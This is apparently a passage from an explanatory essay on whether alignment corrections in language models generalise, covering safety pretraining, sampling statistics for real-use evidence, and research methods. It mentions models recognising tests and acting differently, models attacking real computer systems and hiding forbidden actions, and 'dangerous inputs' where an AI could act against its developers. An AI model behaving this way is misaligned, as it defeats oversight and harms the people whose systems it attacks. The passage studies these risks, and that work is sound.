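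After fine-tuning, the model pretrained with extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply drifts back to its pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more of an unwanted behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that training only on safe text made harmful answers more common after further fine-tuning on unrelated school maths problems, while adding carefully rewritten unsafe material made them less common. Encoding an unwanted feature may therefore sometimes help a model learn when not to use it.

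The best time to introduce such data is uncertain. It may have only a superficial effect if added too late, or interfere with learning basic language if added too early. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), starting in the middle of pretraining produced the safest models in ordinary use.

Some developers already combine measures taken before and after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining text, then using separate SFT and reinforcement learning on the principles the model should follow.

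### Reliable behaviour on realistic inputs

A developer might reply that a correction doesn't have to hold everywhere. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, a spurious correlation left in the model does no harm if no realistic input makes it change an answer. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO on GPT-2 by editing its neurons, which no user can do with a prompt.

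A large random sample of real use would be good evidence that a correction holds, but only the counterexamples to the spurious correlation would test it. Suppose a reviewer checks 300,000 conversations and finds no errors caused by a particular correlation. If 1% of the conversations contain a counterexample, only 3,000 are informative. When there are no failures in n independent cases, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the model might still fail on up to about 0.1% of counterexamples.

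Samples of this size are feasible. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations, although it measures the values Claude expresses rather than its mistakes. A study of spurious correlations would also have to identify the counterexamples, which requires knowing the spurious feature.

Before release, developers can rely only on tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, describes a method that translates a Claude model's activations into words. On 10 of 16 tests, the method detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, compared with a noise level of 4% in ordinary use. On seven tests, the model never mentioned this awareness in its output. The 5% threshold is only slightly above the noise, but the result is a reason to check that behaviour in tests matches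 behaviour in use.

Success on several kinds of unfamiliar input would also support the reply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed fine-tuning methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence than a single matching test, though none of it comes from real use.

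Rare situations are harder to cover. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in acting against its developers. Such situations may be realistic but almost absent from a sample of ordinary conversations, and developers cannot safely create them to test the model. Evidence about these inputs has to come from safer situations, so it depends on how well the correction generalises.

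Current models may be good enough for most purposes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most of them fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future models. Lindsey, however, reports that Claude and other systems have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Any such evidence also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. A sample collected after DPO, for example, would not show any change that RLVR causes later. Developers would have to repeat the measurements after each round of training, including rounds that seem unrelated to the correction.
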